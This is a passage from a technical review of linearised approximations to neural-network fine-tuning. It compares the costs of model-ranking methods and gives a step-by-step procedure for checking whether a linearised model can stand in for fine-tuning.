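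| Method | Scoring all 30 models | Fine-tuning the chosen models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all 30 | 0 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| Gradient score, then fine-tune the top 3 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| Feature score, then fine-tune the top 3 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

The feature score also had the highest rank correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning of the methods they compared. The similarity of last-layer features is the tangent kernel of a linear probe, so the best results came from the simplest linear model. Linearising deeper layers added computation without improving the ranking. LEEP, an earlier method that compares the pretrained model's predictions with the new labels, also found the best model within seven attempts and took even less time.

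Later tests support using linear models for ranking, but with limits. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that the methods of Zancato, Deshpande and their colleagues work because the same tasks are often hard for both a network and its linearisation. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used the largest eigenvalue of the kernel to choose which layers of RoBERTa-base to train with LoRA. On CoLA and SST-2, these layers also gave the lowest training loss. But their condition-number results showed that the choice of weights hardly affected accuracy, so there was little to gain from choosing well. Ranking is most useful when the options differ by more than the linear model's errors.

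### A checking procedure

1. Train a linear probe, a fully fine-tuned network and a linearised model on the same data. Use the same loss and search the learning rate for each. Repeat full fine-tuning with at least one other random seed.
2. Make sure that linearised training has converged, by training for longer or by solving the kernel problem exactly on a subset. Otherwise slow optimisation can look like a failure of the linear approximation.
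3. On test inputs like those the model will meet in use, report the three accuracies and the share of the fine-tuning gain recovered. Report how often the linearised model and the network predict the same category, next to how often two fine-tuned networks do.
4. To find out whether fine-tuning itself stayed linear, also report the relative output difference at the fine-tuned weights, and how much the kernel grew and rotated.
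5. Compare the results with the requirements of the intended use.

| Intended use | Standard needed | Result that rules the linear model out |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting with the linearised model instead of a fine-tuned network | Matching accuracy, within a margin fixed in advance | It falls outside the margin, or a linear probe does equally well |
| Explaining single predictions of a fine-tuned network | Matching outputs | It disagrees with the network more than a second fine-tuning run does, or wrongly predicts what happens when one removes examples and retrains the network |
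| Choosing between tasks, models or training settings | Matching order | On a few cases with known fine-tuning results, its ranking is no better than that of a cheaper score |
| Loading θ0 + Δ into the original network | Matching outputs at the linearised model's own Δ | The original network is clearly less accurate with these weights than the linearised model |
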